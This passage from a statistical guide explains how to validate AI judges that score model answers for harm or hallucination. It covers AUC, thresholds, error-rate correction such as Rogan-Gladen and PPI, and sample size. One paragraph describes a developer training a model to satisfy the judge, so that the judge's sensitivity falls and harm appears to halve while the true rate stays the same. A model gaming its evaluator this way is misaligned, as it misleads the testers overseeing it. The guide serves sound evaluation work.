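| Specificity at 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Kappa at 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Reported harm rate (true rate 43%) | 43% | 0% |
| Average score | 0.49 | 0.24 |

An AUC of 0.92 therefore validates the judge's ranking but does not show whether a harm rate based on its verdicts is close to correct. To interpret the rate, a reader also needs the threshold, the data the tester used to choose it, and the error rates at that threshold. Even the 43% in the first column is correct partly by luck, because one missed harmful answer and one false alarm cancel out.

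Kappa falls because it depends on the verdicts at one threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore it.

The drop in the average score affects calibration, which is the match between scores and actual frequencies. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are harmful. A judge can be well calibrated and have a low AUC, or the reverse. For example, a judge that gave every answer a score of 0.43 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with an AUC of 0.5. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), reports a milder case. The best-calibrated method's scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.083 on average, after a correction, but its AUC was only 0.527. Another method's scores differed by 0.372, yet it had a higher AUC of 0.638.

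When the labels are only yes or no, the version of rank correlation in the table equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it adds nothing to AUC. It becomes useful when people grade severity. Suppose people rate the severity of four answers as 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as harmful. If the judge scores them 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, both harmful answers score higher than both harmless ones, so AUC is 1. But the judge has reversed the order within each group, and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.6. A tester who wants to know whether the judge gives the worst harms the highest scores should report the correlation as well.

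### Choosing a threshold

The invented tester's judge gives marks from 1 to 5. The breakdown below is also invented, but it is consistent with the four counts in her validation set.

| Mark | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 |

The pair formula gives an AUC of 0.93. If she had kept only the verdicts, the ROC curve would have a single point between its two ends, and the area under it would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.875. Comparing the AUC of a judge that gives scores with that of a judge that gives only verdicts is therefore unfair.

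She could have put the threshold elsewhere. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The last column is calculated for a safer model with a true harm rate of 2%, assuming the same error rates.

| Marks that count as harmful | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Reported harm rate | Precision | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.025 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
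| 4 and 5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 39% | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The true rate in the validation set is 20%, and with the same judge and the same AUC she could have reported 14%, 25% or 39%.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Counting only marks of 5 as harmful gives 16 misses and 4 false alarms. Counting 4 and 5 gives 6 misses and 16 false alarms, and counting 3 to 5 gives 2 misses and 40 false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, counting only 5 is best, with 20 errors in total. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, counting 4 and 5 is best, and if it is ten times as bad, counting 3 to 5 is best. A tester who only wants an accurate rate has a different aim, since she can correct for known error rates afterwards.

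An evaluator should choose the threshold on one labelled set and measure the error rates on another, as with a judge's prompt. For example, in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on validation data, then applied the chosen ones unchanged to answers from other sources.

A default threshold can make two judges look more different than they are. On the pooled benchmarks that Padhi and colleagues used, the smaller Granite Guardian had an AUC of 0.782 and Google's ShieldGemma-27B had 0.772. When the researchers took each judge's verdict from the word it generated, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.5, Granite Guardian found 75% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma only 30%. When they set each judge's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%, Granite Guardian found 50% and ShieldGemma 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore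 due to the default threshold. ShieldGemma also used a narrower policy, "dangerous content", which may explain some of its low scores.

Testers make other choices besides the threshold. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, recommends that researchers report where the training labels came from, how they calibrated the detector, and how they combined the scores for parts of an answer into a single score.

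### Rare harms and precision

AUC stays the same when harmful answers become rarer, provided that the scores within each group keep the same distribution. If we replace each harmless answer among the seven with ten copies, the judge orders 110 of the 120 pairs correctly. AUC is still 0.92 because each harmful answer has the same chance as before of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one. Precision at a threshold of 0.5, however, falls from 2 in 3 to 2 in 12, because the single false alarm has become ten.

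Researchers disagree about whether this makes AUC misleading for rare events. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive, since a small false-positive rate can still mean a large number of false positives. It recommends the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that the area under that curve is lower because it measures something else, and that AUC does not overestimate anything. That is correct as far as ranking goes, but a tester reporting how often a model does something rare needs to know how many of the judge's flags are false, which AUC doesn't measure.

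The area under the precision-recall curve is harder to interpret than AUC because its baseline depends on prevalence. A judge that scores at random gets an area about equal to the prevalence. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), 76.5% of one model's answers contained hallucinations, so a detector called RadFlag did slightly worse than guessing with a precision-recall area of 73%. Its AUC was 37%. For another model, whose hallucination rate was 44%, the detector's AUC was higher, at 45%, but its precision-recall area was only 39%. Reports of this area should therefore include the prevalence. The estimated curve is also imprecise when there are few positive cases, as *Resolving power* (2023) warns.

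For rare harms, sensitivity at a fixed low false-positive rate is often the most useful single number. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that AUC equals 1 minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each harmful answer in turn. In the small example, the three rates are 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 1/12, so the AUC is 11/12. This average includes thresholds too low for any tester to use, so a judge's AUC can rise without any improvement at low false-positive rates.

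In Padhi and colleagues' results, the larger Granite Guardian had a higher AUC than Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta (0.871 against 0.826). But with the false-positive rate held at 1%, Llama Guard detected 32% of the harmful items and Granite Guardian 29%. At 0.1%, Granite Guardian detected more, 7% against 3%, but that comparison is fragile because the benchmarks contained only about 6,700 benign items, so each judge's threshold depends on roughly seven false alarms.

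### Easy negatives

Copying the harmless answers did not change AUC, but adding easier ones raises it. Suppose the tester adds 100 plainly harmless answers, such as recipes, and the judge scores them all 0. There are now 312 pairs, of which 311 are in the right order, and AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.997. The judge is the same, and at a threshold of 0.5 it still misses one harmful answer in three and raises one false alarm.

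This is another reason to validate a judge on answers like the ones it will mark. If the tester needs extra cases, she can report a separate AUC for each kind, for example one for harmful answers against refusals and another for harmful answers against borderline advice.

Another precaution is to test a very simple method on the same data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) did this in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 hallucination detectors, most of which look for signs of error in a model's internal activity. On HaluEval, a widely used collection of correct and hallucinated answers, a baseline that used no information about the model and measured only the overlap in wording between the two answers had an AUC of 0.98. A high AUC on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises false statements, because differences in wording alone could produce it.

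*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports AUCs of 0.977 and 0.978 on 4,500 HaluEval test items. Results on this test set can't show whether the classifier learned something about truth, though it may well have.

### Three validations with data from elsewhere

AUC is the standard measure for hallucination detectors. *OpenHalDet* (2026), for instance, compares 16 of them mainly by AUC. The same classifier can have a very different AUC on data from another source.

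Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their detectors on two sets of freely written answers, where the wording baseline did no better than chance. On HaluBench, which had 500 answers, half of them hallucinated, and labels from an automated judge, the best detectors reached an AUC of about 0.91. On RAGTruth, which had 500 answers and labels from human experts, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. One explanation for the gap is that the better detectors had learned what the automated judge tends to flag, but the two sets also contain different tasks, so the labels may not be responsible. The comparison uses AUC because ranking detectors doesn't require a threshold. Reporting a hallucination rate with one of them would still require choosing a threshold and measuring its errors.

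Jeon and colleagues trained small harm classifiers on labels from a majority vote of seven automated judges. They report AUCs of 0.939 for a classifier with 150 million parameters and 0.929 for one with 400 million. They then tested both on 42,899 responses to prompts from two other benchmarks, using the thresholds chosen earlier.

| Classifier | AUC | Sensitivity, other sources | Precision, other sources |
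|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.939 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 400 million parameters | 0.929 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The two AUCs are almost the same, but one classifier missed 42% of the harmful cases and the other was wrong about 70% of its flags. The reference labels are also a problem, because Jeon and colleagues took them from the original benchmarks, where they describe the prompts, and did not label the responses. A safe refusal of a dangerous request could therefore count as harmful. The published rates imply that only 4 to 5% of the responses had a harmful label, which is surprisingly few for benchmarks made up mostly of dangerous requests. The results on other sources are a good reason to doubt the AUCs, but they don't give reliable error rates.

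When Jeon and colleagues kept only the responses on which the seven judges largely agreed, their classifiers' AUCs rose to between 0.978 and 0.993. They conclude that noisy labels had limited the classifiers' performance. This may be partly true, but removing contested responses also removes the difficult ones, so AUC would have risen even if every label had been correct.

A judge's AUC can depend heavily on what the labels mean. Padhi and colleagues tested the larger Granite Guardian on two sets of about 450 model replies to prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous. Its AUC was 0.979 when the positive cases were harmful replies and 0.786 when they were all replies that complied with the request, harmful or not. The judge scored harm both times, so the lower AUC is a poor measure of how well it judges harm, but it does show that a good harm judge can be a mediocre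 detector of refusals.

### An interval for AUC

AUC comes from pairs, and the invented validation set has 40 × 160 = 6,400 of them. They are far from independent, because each answer appears in many pairs, so treating AUC as a percentage of 6,400 cases would give an interval that is much too narrow. A method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 works with the answers instead:

1. For each harmful answer, find the share of harmless answers that it outscores, with ties counted as half. The variance of these 40 shares is 0.0174.
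2. For each harmless answer, find the share of harmful answers that outscore it. The variance of these 160 shares is 0.0152.
3. Divide each variance by its number of answers, add the results and take the square root:

standard error = √(0.0174/40 + 0.0152/160) = 0.023

The 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the 40 harmful answers, so labelling another 40 harmful answers would narrow the interval much more than labelling another 160 harmless ones.

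The bootstrap gives a similar interval with less algebra. The tester recalculates AUC on each of 1,000 resamples of her 200 answers and takes the middle 95% of the values. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this for every AUC above 0.85. They also recalculated AUC after shuffling the labels at random, which should give about 0.5 and helps catch mistakes in the code. If several answers come from the same prompt, the tester should resample prompts rather than answers. Jeon and colleagues' 42,899 responses came from only 1,400 prompts, so they contain much less information than 42,899 independent responses would.

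For a judge with no skill at all, the standard error is approximately

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*))

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of positive and negative cases. Hussain and Kantarcioglu held back a fifth of each data set for testing. For RAGTruth that is about 100 answers, 31 of one kind and 69 of the other, which gives a standard error of 0.063. Pure guessing would usually land between 0.38 and 0.62. Their results of 0.43 to 0.57 are all consistent with chance, but a test this small could also have missed a detector that was slightly better than chance.

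These intervals account only for the choice of answers, not for the judge's settings, which can also change AUC. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) therefore reports bootstrap intervals for its hallucination detectors and, separately, each detector's lowest and highest AUC across 15 combinations of settings. Some detectors had the same AUC throughout because they did not use those settings, while the AUC of others varied with the settings chosen.

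## Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

A reader who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the harm rate people would have found. The invented tester reported a rate of 22%, which corrects to an estimate of 16%. That estimate is much less certain than her 22% appears to be.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

Suppose that 64 of the tester's 400 answers are harmful, which is 16%. Her judge has a sensitivity of 0.85, so it should flag about 54 of them. Its specificity is 0.90, so it should also flag about 34 of the 336 harmless answers. That makes about 88 flags, for a reported rate of 22%.

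In general, if *θ* is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the expected judged rate is

*p* = *θ* × Se + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − Sp)

For this judge the formula simplifies to *p* = 0.10 + 0.75*θ*. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still get a harm rate of about 10%, and one that always did would get 85%. The judge also shrinks differences between models. If one model's true rate is 10 points above another's, the judged rates differ by only 7.5 points, even when the judge's error rates are the same for both.

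The judged rate is too high when harm is rare and too low when it is common. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is *θ* = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)). For this judge, that is 0.10/0.25 = 40%, where correction would only add noise.

Solving the formula for *θ* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

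*θ* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.16

The numerator subtracts the rate at which the judge would flag a perfectly harmless model, and dividing by the denominator undoes the shrinking. Statisticians call the denominator Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate.

### The interval for the corrected rate

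The corrected rate depends on three sample estimates: *p* from the 400 judged answers, Sp from the 160 harmless answers in the validation set, and Se from the 40 harmful ones. If only *p* is one point too high, the corrected rate is 1/*J* = 1.33 points too high. If only Sp is one point too high, the corrected rate is (1 − *θ*)/*J* = 1.12 points too high. If only Se is one point too high, the corrected rate is *θ*/*J* = 0.21 points too low.

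Squaring these multipliers, applying them to the usual variance of a proportion and adding up gives

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of judged answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the validation set.

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 400 judged answers | 0.22 × 0.78 / 400 = 0.00043 | 47% |
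| 160 harmless validation answers | 0.84² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 160 = 0.00040 | 44% |
| 40 harmful validation answers | 0.16² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 40 = 0.00008 | 9% |

The terms add up to 0.00091. Taking the square root and dividing by 0.75 gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 8% to 24%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 18% to 26%, which is half as wide and does not contain the corrected estimate of 16%.

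Even if the judge marked unlimited answers, the interval would still run from about 10% to 22% with the same validation set. More human labels would be most useful on harmless answers, because most of the model's answers are harmless, so a small error in specificity affects many of them. For estimating the same judge's AUC, extra labels on harmful answers were more useful, so a tester should decide what to estimate before paying for labels.

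### Lee and colleagues' method

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to language-model judges. Their interval uses the same three terms, with an adjustment for small samples. Before calculating, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each half of the validation set, and about two of each to the judged answers. Without this adjustment, a judge that made no mistakes on 16 harmless answers would get an estimated specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. The adjustment barely changes the invented tester's interval, which still runs from 8% to 24%.

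They also propose a way to divide a fixed number of human labels between the two kinds of answer. The tester first labels a small pilot set, for example ten of each kind, and estimates the judge's error rates from it. She then aims for

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se))

For the invented judge, this gives about 149 harmless answers and 51 harmful ones. The rule assumes an accurate judge, for which *p* is close to *θ*. Here *p* is too high, so the rule gives slightly too many harmful answers, and the existing split of 160 and 40 is a little better. Both splits are clearly better than 100 of each, which would widen the interval from ±7.9 points to ±8.7.

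A tester usually can't know which answers are harmful before someone labels them. If she finds candidates by picking answers the judge flagged, the set will contain too few of the harmful answers the judge missed, and the judge's sensitivity will look better than it is. She needs another way to find candidates, such as using prompts that have produced harmful answers before.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with a judge sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judged rate almost never contained it, except at a few of the true rates.

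They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred each of six models to its opponents. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the pairs served as the validation set. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials. But the intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

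The results for rankings were mixed. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never ranked all six models in the same order as people did, while the corrected rates did so in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates matched the human order in 86% of trials and the corrected rates in only 46%, because GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good and the small validation set added noise. When the validation set grew to 40% of the pairs, the correction helped again, with a match in 75% of trials against 61% for the raw rates. A tester who has few labels and only wants a ranking may therefore be better off without the correction.

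The method also works for marks with more than two levels. The tester replaces the two error rates with a table showing, for answers that deserve each mark, how often the judge gives each possible mark, then inverts the table. With six levels she has 30 separate rates to estimate, so she will need to collect many more labels for levels that people rarely use, or merge those levels with others.

### When human labels alone are better

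A tester with 200 human labels available could skip the judge and have people mark 200 of the answers she wants to evaluate. If the true rate is 16%, the standard error would be √(0.16 × 0.84 / 200) = 2.6 points. The corrected judge has a standard error of 4.0 points, which would fall only to 2.9 with unlimited judged answers, so in this invented example using the judge makes the estimated rate less precise.

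Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate does better than the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected rate never does better unless both exceed about 0.854, whatever the true rate. If both are 0.90, it does better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For the invented judge, their general formula gives a range of 23% to 71%. These ranges assume unlimited judged answers, so in practice they are narrower. The comparison is least favourable to the corrected rate when harms are rare, and rare harms are what many safety testers are looking for.

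Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The stronger argument for the correction is that a tester may be able to reuse one set of labels for many models, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next.

### Prediction-powered inference

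Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same data to estimate how far the judge's overall rate is from people's, without separating misses from false alarms. In the validation set, the judge flagged 25% of the answers and people flagged 20%, so the judge's rate was 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from the reported 22% gives a corrected rate of 17%.

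A later version, PPI++, controls how much the judge's verdicts count. It starts from the human rate in the validation set and adjusts it by a fraction *λ* of the difference between the judged rates in the two sets:

*θ* = 0.20 + *λ* × (0.22 − 0.25)

If *λ* is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and if *λ* is 0, it uses human labels alone. The best value depends on the sample sizes and on how closely the judge follows people. With *m* labelled answers, and with *θ*, Se and *p* taken from the validation set, it is

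*λ* = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *θ*(Se − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 400/600 × 0.12/0.1875 = 0.43

That gives a rate of 18.7%. The table compares the methods on the invented data.

| Method | Harm rate | 95% interval | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 22% | 18% to 26% | The judge's errors cancel out |
| Rogan-Gladen | 16% | 8% to 24% | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets |
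| 200 human labels alone | 20% | 14% to 26% | The labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers |
| PPI | 17% | 11% to 23% | The judge's rate is off by the same amount in both sets |
| PPI++ | 19% | 14% to 23% | As for human labels alone |

The four methods that use human labels give compatible estimates, and PPI++ is the most precise. Adding the 400 judged answers to the human labels improves the estimate about as much as 95 more human labels would. This gain is small, but the judge's verdicts cost little to collect.

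Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. They also show that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because they make a different assumption about the validation set. Chen and colleagues assume that answers are chosen for human labeling purely at random. Lee and colleagues allow the validation set to have a different share of positive cases from the test set, as it will if the tester deliberately collects harmful answers or reuses labels from an earlier model.

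Suppose the tester had built a validation set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. Her judge would flag 85 of the harmful answers and 10 of the harmless ones. That is 47.5% of the set, 2.5 points below the human rate of 50%. PPI would raise her reported rate from 22% to 24.5%, moving it away from the true 16%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 16%, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many answers of each kind are in the set.

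PPI therefore needs a random sample of labelled answers from every model, while Rogan-Gladen needs only one set of labels if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. PPI also works directly on average scores, such as a mean mark out of five, without a table of error rates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most PPI methods for AI evaluation assume that earlier human verdicts do not affect which answers people see next. Testers who use earlier verdicts to choose which answers to label need a different version.

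### Whether error rates carry over to another model

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 16% of the time, and the judge catches 85% of those answers from each model. Its specificity is 0.90 on the first model and 0.80 on the second. The invented judge's false alarms were mostly refusals that repeated the dangerous request, so this could easily happen if the second model often restates requests before refusing them. The first model's judged rate is 22%, and the second's is 0.136 + 0.84 × 0.20 ≈ 30%.

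Correcting the second model's rate with the first model's error rates gives (0.304 − 0.10)/0.75 = 27%. The first model's corrected rate is 16%, so the gap between two equally safe models has grown from 8 points to 11. The general formula for the error is

error = [*θ* × (Se − Se′) − (1 − *θ*) × (Sp − Sp′)] / *J*′

where the marks with a dash belong to the model that supplied the labels. When harm is rare, nearly all the error comes from the difference in specificity.

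*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured such differences on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler could check every verdict against the key, so disagreement between human labellers did not affect the results. The table shows the error rates of one judge, Gemma 4 31B. A positive is a correct answer, so specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge marked wrong.

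| Subject | Sensitivity: Gemma 3 | Sensitivity: Qwen 2.5 | Specificity: Gemma 3 | Specificity: Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| Biology | 0.746 | 0.975 | 0.435 | 0.553 |
| Law | 0.768 | 0.850 | 0.624 | 0.637 |
| Engineering | 0.475 | 0.512 | 0.891 | 0.915 |

The judge's error rates differ more by subject than by model in most of these comparisons. In biology, the judge accepts most correct answers but also many wrong ones, while in engineering it rejects most wrong answers but also many correct ones. Error rates from one subject would not properly correct scores in the other.

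In biology, the tested model also matters a great deal. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores with Mistral Large as the judge put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, as a tester might if she had labels only for an older model. This correction made the wrong conclusion look much stronger. Gemma 3's estimated accuracy fell to 24%, against a true value of 77%, and it appeared to be 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval from 19 to 49.

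Using Gemma 3's own error rates for Gemma 3 removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, also using labels from both models, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points. Most of its intervals for biology lay entirely above the true difference.

Fiedler recommends comparing *J* between the models before sharing error rates. In biology the difference in *J* was large enough to give a clear warning. In maths it was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 8.9 points when the two were almost equal. The check also misses changes in sensitivity and specificity that cancel out. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.10 higher on the new model and its specificity 0.10 lower, *J* is the same for both, but the formula above gives an error of 13 points at a true rate of 16%. Comparing sensitivity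 and specificity separately is safer.

One reason for such differences is that judges, as mentioned earlier, tend to accept their own mistakes in other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this leads judges to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and that they understate the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper recommends measuring error rates for every pairing of model and judge. A tester who reuses old labels on a newer, stronger model is therefore likely to be wrong in a predictable direction.

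There is also evidence that error rates can carry over well enough to be useful. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school pupils. The judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught under 25% of invalid feedback. With majority voting among all 14 judges, the largest error in a model's estimated quality was 14.8%. A correction that modelled each judge's two error rates, using human labels on the feedback of five models, reduced this to 1.2%. All the feedback concerned one narrow task, and the researchers had human labels for only six models, so this only weakly supports sharing error rates more widely.

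Language can matter in the same way as subject. The invented tester's validation set contains only English answers, so it can't support a correction for answers in Korean or Hindi. For judges that report confidence instead of a verdict, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

Training a model to satisfy the judge is probably the worst case, because it changes the error rates in the developer's favour. Suppose a developer trains on the judge's verdicts and the true harm rate stays at 16%, but the judge's sensitivity to harmful answers falls from 0.85 to 0.50 for the new model. The judged rate drops from 22% to 16.4%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 8.5%, so harm appears to have nearly halved even though the true rate is unchanged.

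A tester who knows what causes the judge's errors can correct the rate separately for each kind of answer. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group's rate, and then averaging the corrected rates, weighted by group size. The tester in the invented example could do the same for refusals and other answers. Each group needs its own labels, so this works only when there are few groups.

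### When the correction fails

The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a judge flags the same share of harmful and harmless answers, so its rate is the same for every model. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the inputs cause very large errors in the corrected rate. On Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09, and the Rogan-Gladen interval for the model's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%. PPI++ is less affected because *λ* shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the result depends increasingly on the human labels.

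A very small validation set has a similar effect even if the judge is good. With 4 harmful and 16 harmless answers and the same measured error rates, the invented tester's interval would run from below zero to 35%. Correcting the rate can then be worse than leaving it alone, because correction replaces a known kind of bias with a large random error. Fiedler cites veterinary epidemiology research that found the corrected estimate can be further from the truth on average.

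The formula can also give impossible values. If the judge flagged 8% of a safer model's answers, the corrected rate would be (0.08 − 0.10)/0.75 = −2.7%. The judge would have flagged fewer answers than its measured false-alarm rate predicts even if every answer were harmless. This could be due to chance, or the judge's specificity could be higher on this model. Lee and colleagues set such estimates to zero, which is reasonable for a final figure, but a reader may take 0% as evidence that the model is harmless. The interval here extends up to about 5%, so the tester should also report that limit and the calculation that gave −2.7%.

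For harms this rare, it is usually better to have people check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Checking the flagged answers removes the false alarms directly, so the tester no longer has to estimate specificity to within a percentage point or two.

### What a reader needs from the record

A reader can do all the calculations above from six numbers: the judge's 88 flags, the 400 answers it judged, and the four counts in the validation table. To know which calculation is right, the reader also needs to know how the tester chose the validation answers.

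| How the tester chose the validation answers | Suitable correction |
|---|---|
| At random from the same model's answers to the same kind of prompt | PPI++, PPI or Rogan-Gladen |
| To include a set number of harmful and harmless answers | Rogan-Gladen |
| By the judge's verdict, for example 100 flagged and 100 passed | Weight the harmful share in each group by how often the judge gives that verdict |
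| From another model's answers | Rogan-Gladen, if there is evidence that the error rates carry over |

In the third case, if people found 68% of the flagged answers and 4% of the passed answers harmful, the estimate would be 0.22 × 0.68 + 0.78 × 0.04 = 18%. Calculating sensitivity directly from such a set would give the wrong answer, and a reader who saw only the four counts would not know it was wrong.

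Any record should include the judge's details and the count of missing verdicts. A correction also needs the name of the model that wrote the validation answers. If the evaluation covers several subjects or languages, it needs the four counts for each one, because the biology and engineering results show how misleading a pooled error rate can be.

The record should state whether the published rate is raw or corrected, and by which method. A reader who mistook a corrected 16% for a raw rate and corrected it again would get 8%.

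## Sample size and the precision of a result

The intervals for the invented tester's harm rate assume that her 400 answers are independent. That was reasonable, because she sent 400 different prompts once each. But "n = 400" could also describe 40 prompts with ten answers each, 100 prompts in four versions each, 200 answers that two people each labelled, or the runs left after the tester threw out 50 of 450. The score is more precise in some of these cases than in others, so the record should give each count separately.

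Tuning an evaluation can also reduce the number of items left for the final score. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, that testers tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of a benchmark's items and report results only on the 20 to 30% they have not looked at. For a benchmark of 400 items, that would leave 80 to 120 for the final score.

### The standard error of one score

If each item gets a yes-or-no mark and the items are independent, the standard error of a rate *p* is

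√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.22 × 0.78 / 400) = 2.1 percentage points

This gives the 95% interval of 18% to 26% used earlier. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts. The standard error would be 4.1 points with 100 prompts and 1.0 with 1,600.

For marks that aren't yes-or-no, such as a score from 1 to 5, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √*n*. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the yes-or-no formula even for marks that could be fractions, which tends to make the intervals too wide. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score.

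### More answers per item

A model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a score varies with the answers as well as the items. With *n* items and *K* repeats of each,

variance of the mean = (between-item variance + within-item variance / *K*) / *n*

Between-item variance is how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to another, and within-item variance is how much its scores vary on the same item. Running each item several times averages out only the within-item variance.

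Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average is 60%. Every item's solve rate is 30 points from that average, so the between-item variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-item variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy items and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the hard ones, which averages 0.15. With one answer per item, the standard error is √((0.09 + 0.15)/100), or 4.9 points. With ten answers per item, it is 3.2 points, and with unlimited answers it would still be 3.0.

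The ten repeats produce 1,000 answers. The tester should average the answers to each item first, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. A common mistake is to put *n* = 1,000 into the formula for a proportion, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points, less than half the correct figure.

Adding new items usually improves precision more than repeating existing ones. In this example, about 230 items with one answer each would give the same precision as 100 items with ten answers each. But somebody has to write the new items, while repeats require only computing time.

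Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the answers from varying. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and at temperature zero the model always gives the more probable one. It would then solve all the easy items and none of the hard ones. Its accuracy would drop from 60% to 50%, and the standard error would be 5.0 points however often the tester repeated the run.

With only one answer per item, a tester can't separate the variance due to the choice of prompts from the variance due to chance in the model's answers, but the ordinary formula includes both. The hypothetical tester wrote in her record that her 2.1 points cover only the choice of prompts. She should have written that they cover both.

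### Items that come in groups

Suppose her 400 prompts were really 100 requests, each written in four ways. If a model gives a harmful answer to one version, it will probably do so for the others, so the fourth version tells her less than a new request would. Let the correlation between marks in the same group be 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For groups of *m* items with correlation *ρ*, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

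1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

The 400 prompts therefore carry as much information as 400/2.5 = 160 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.3 points, and the interval becomes 16% to 28%.

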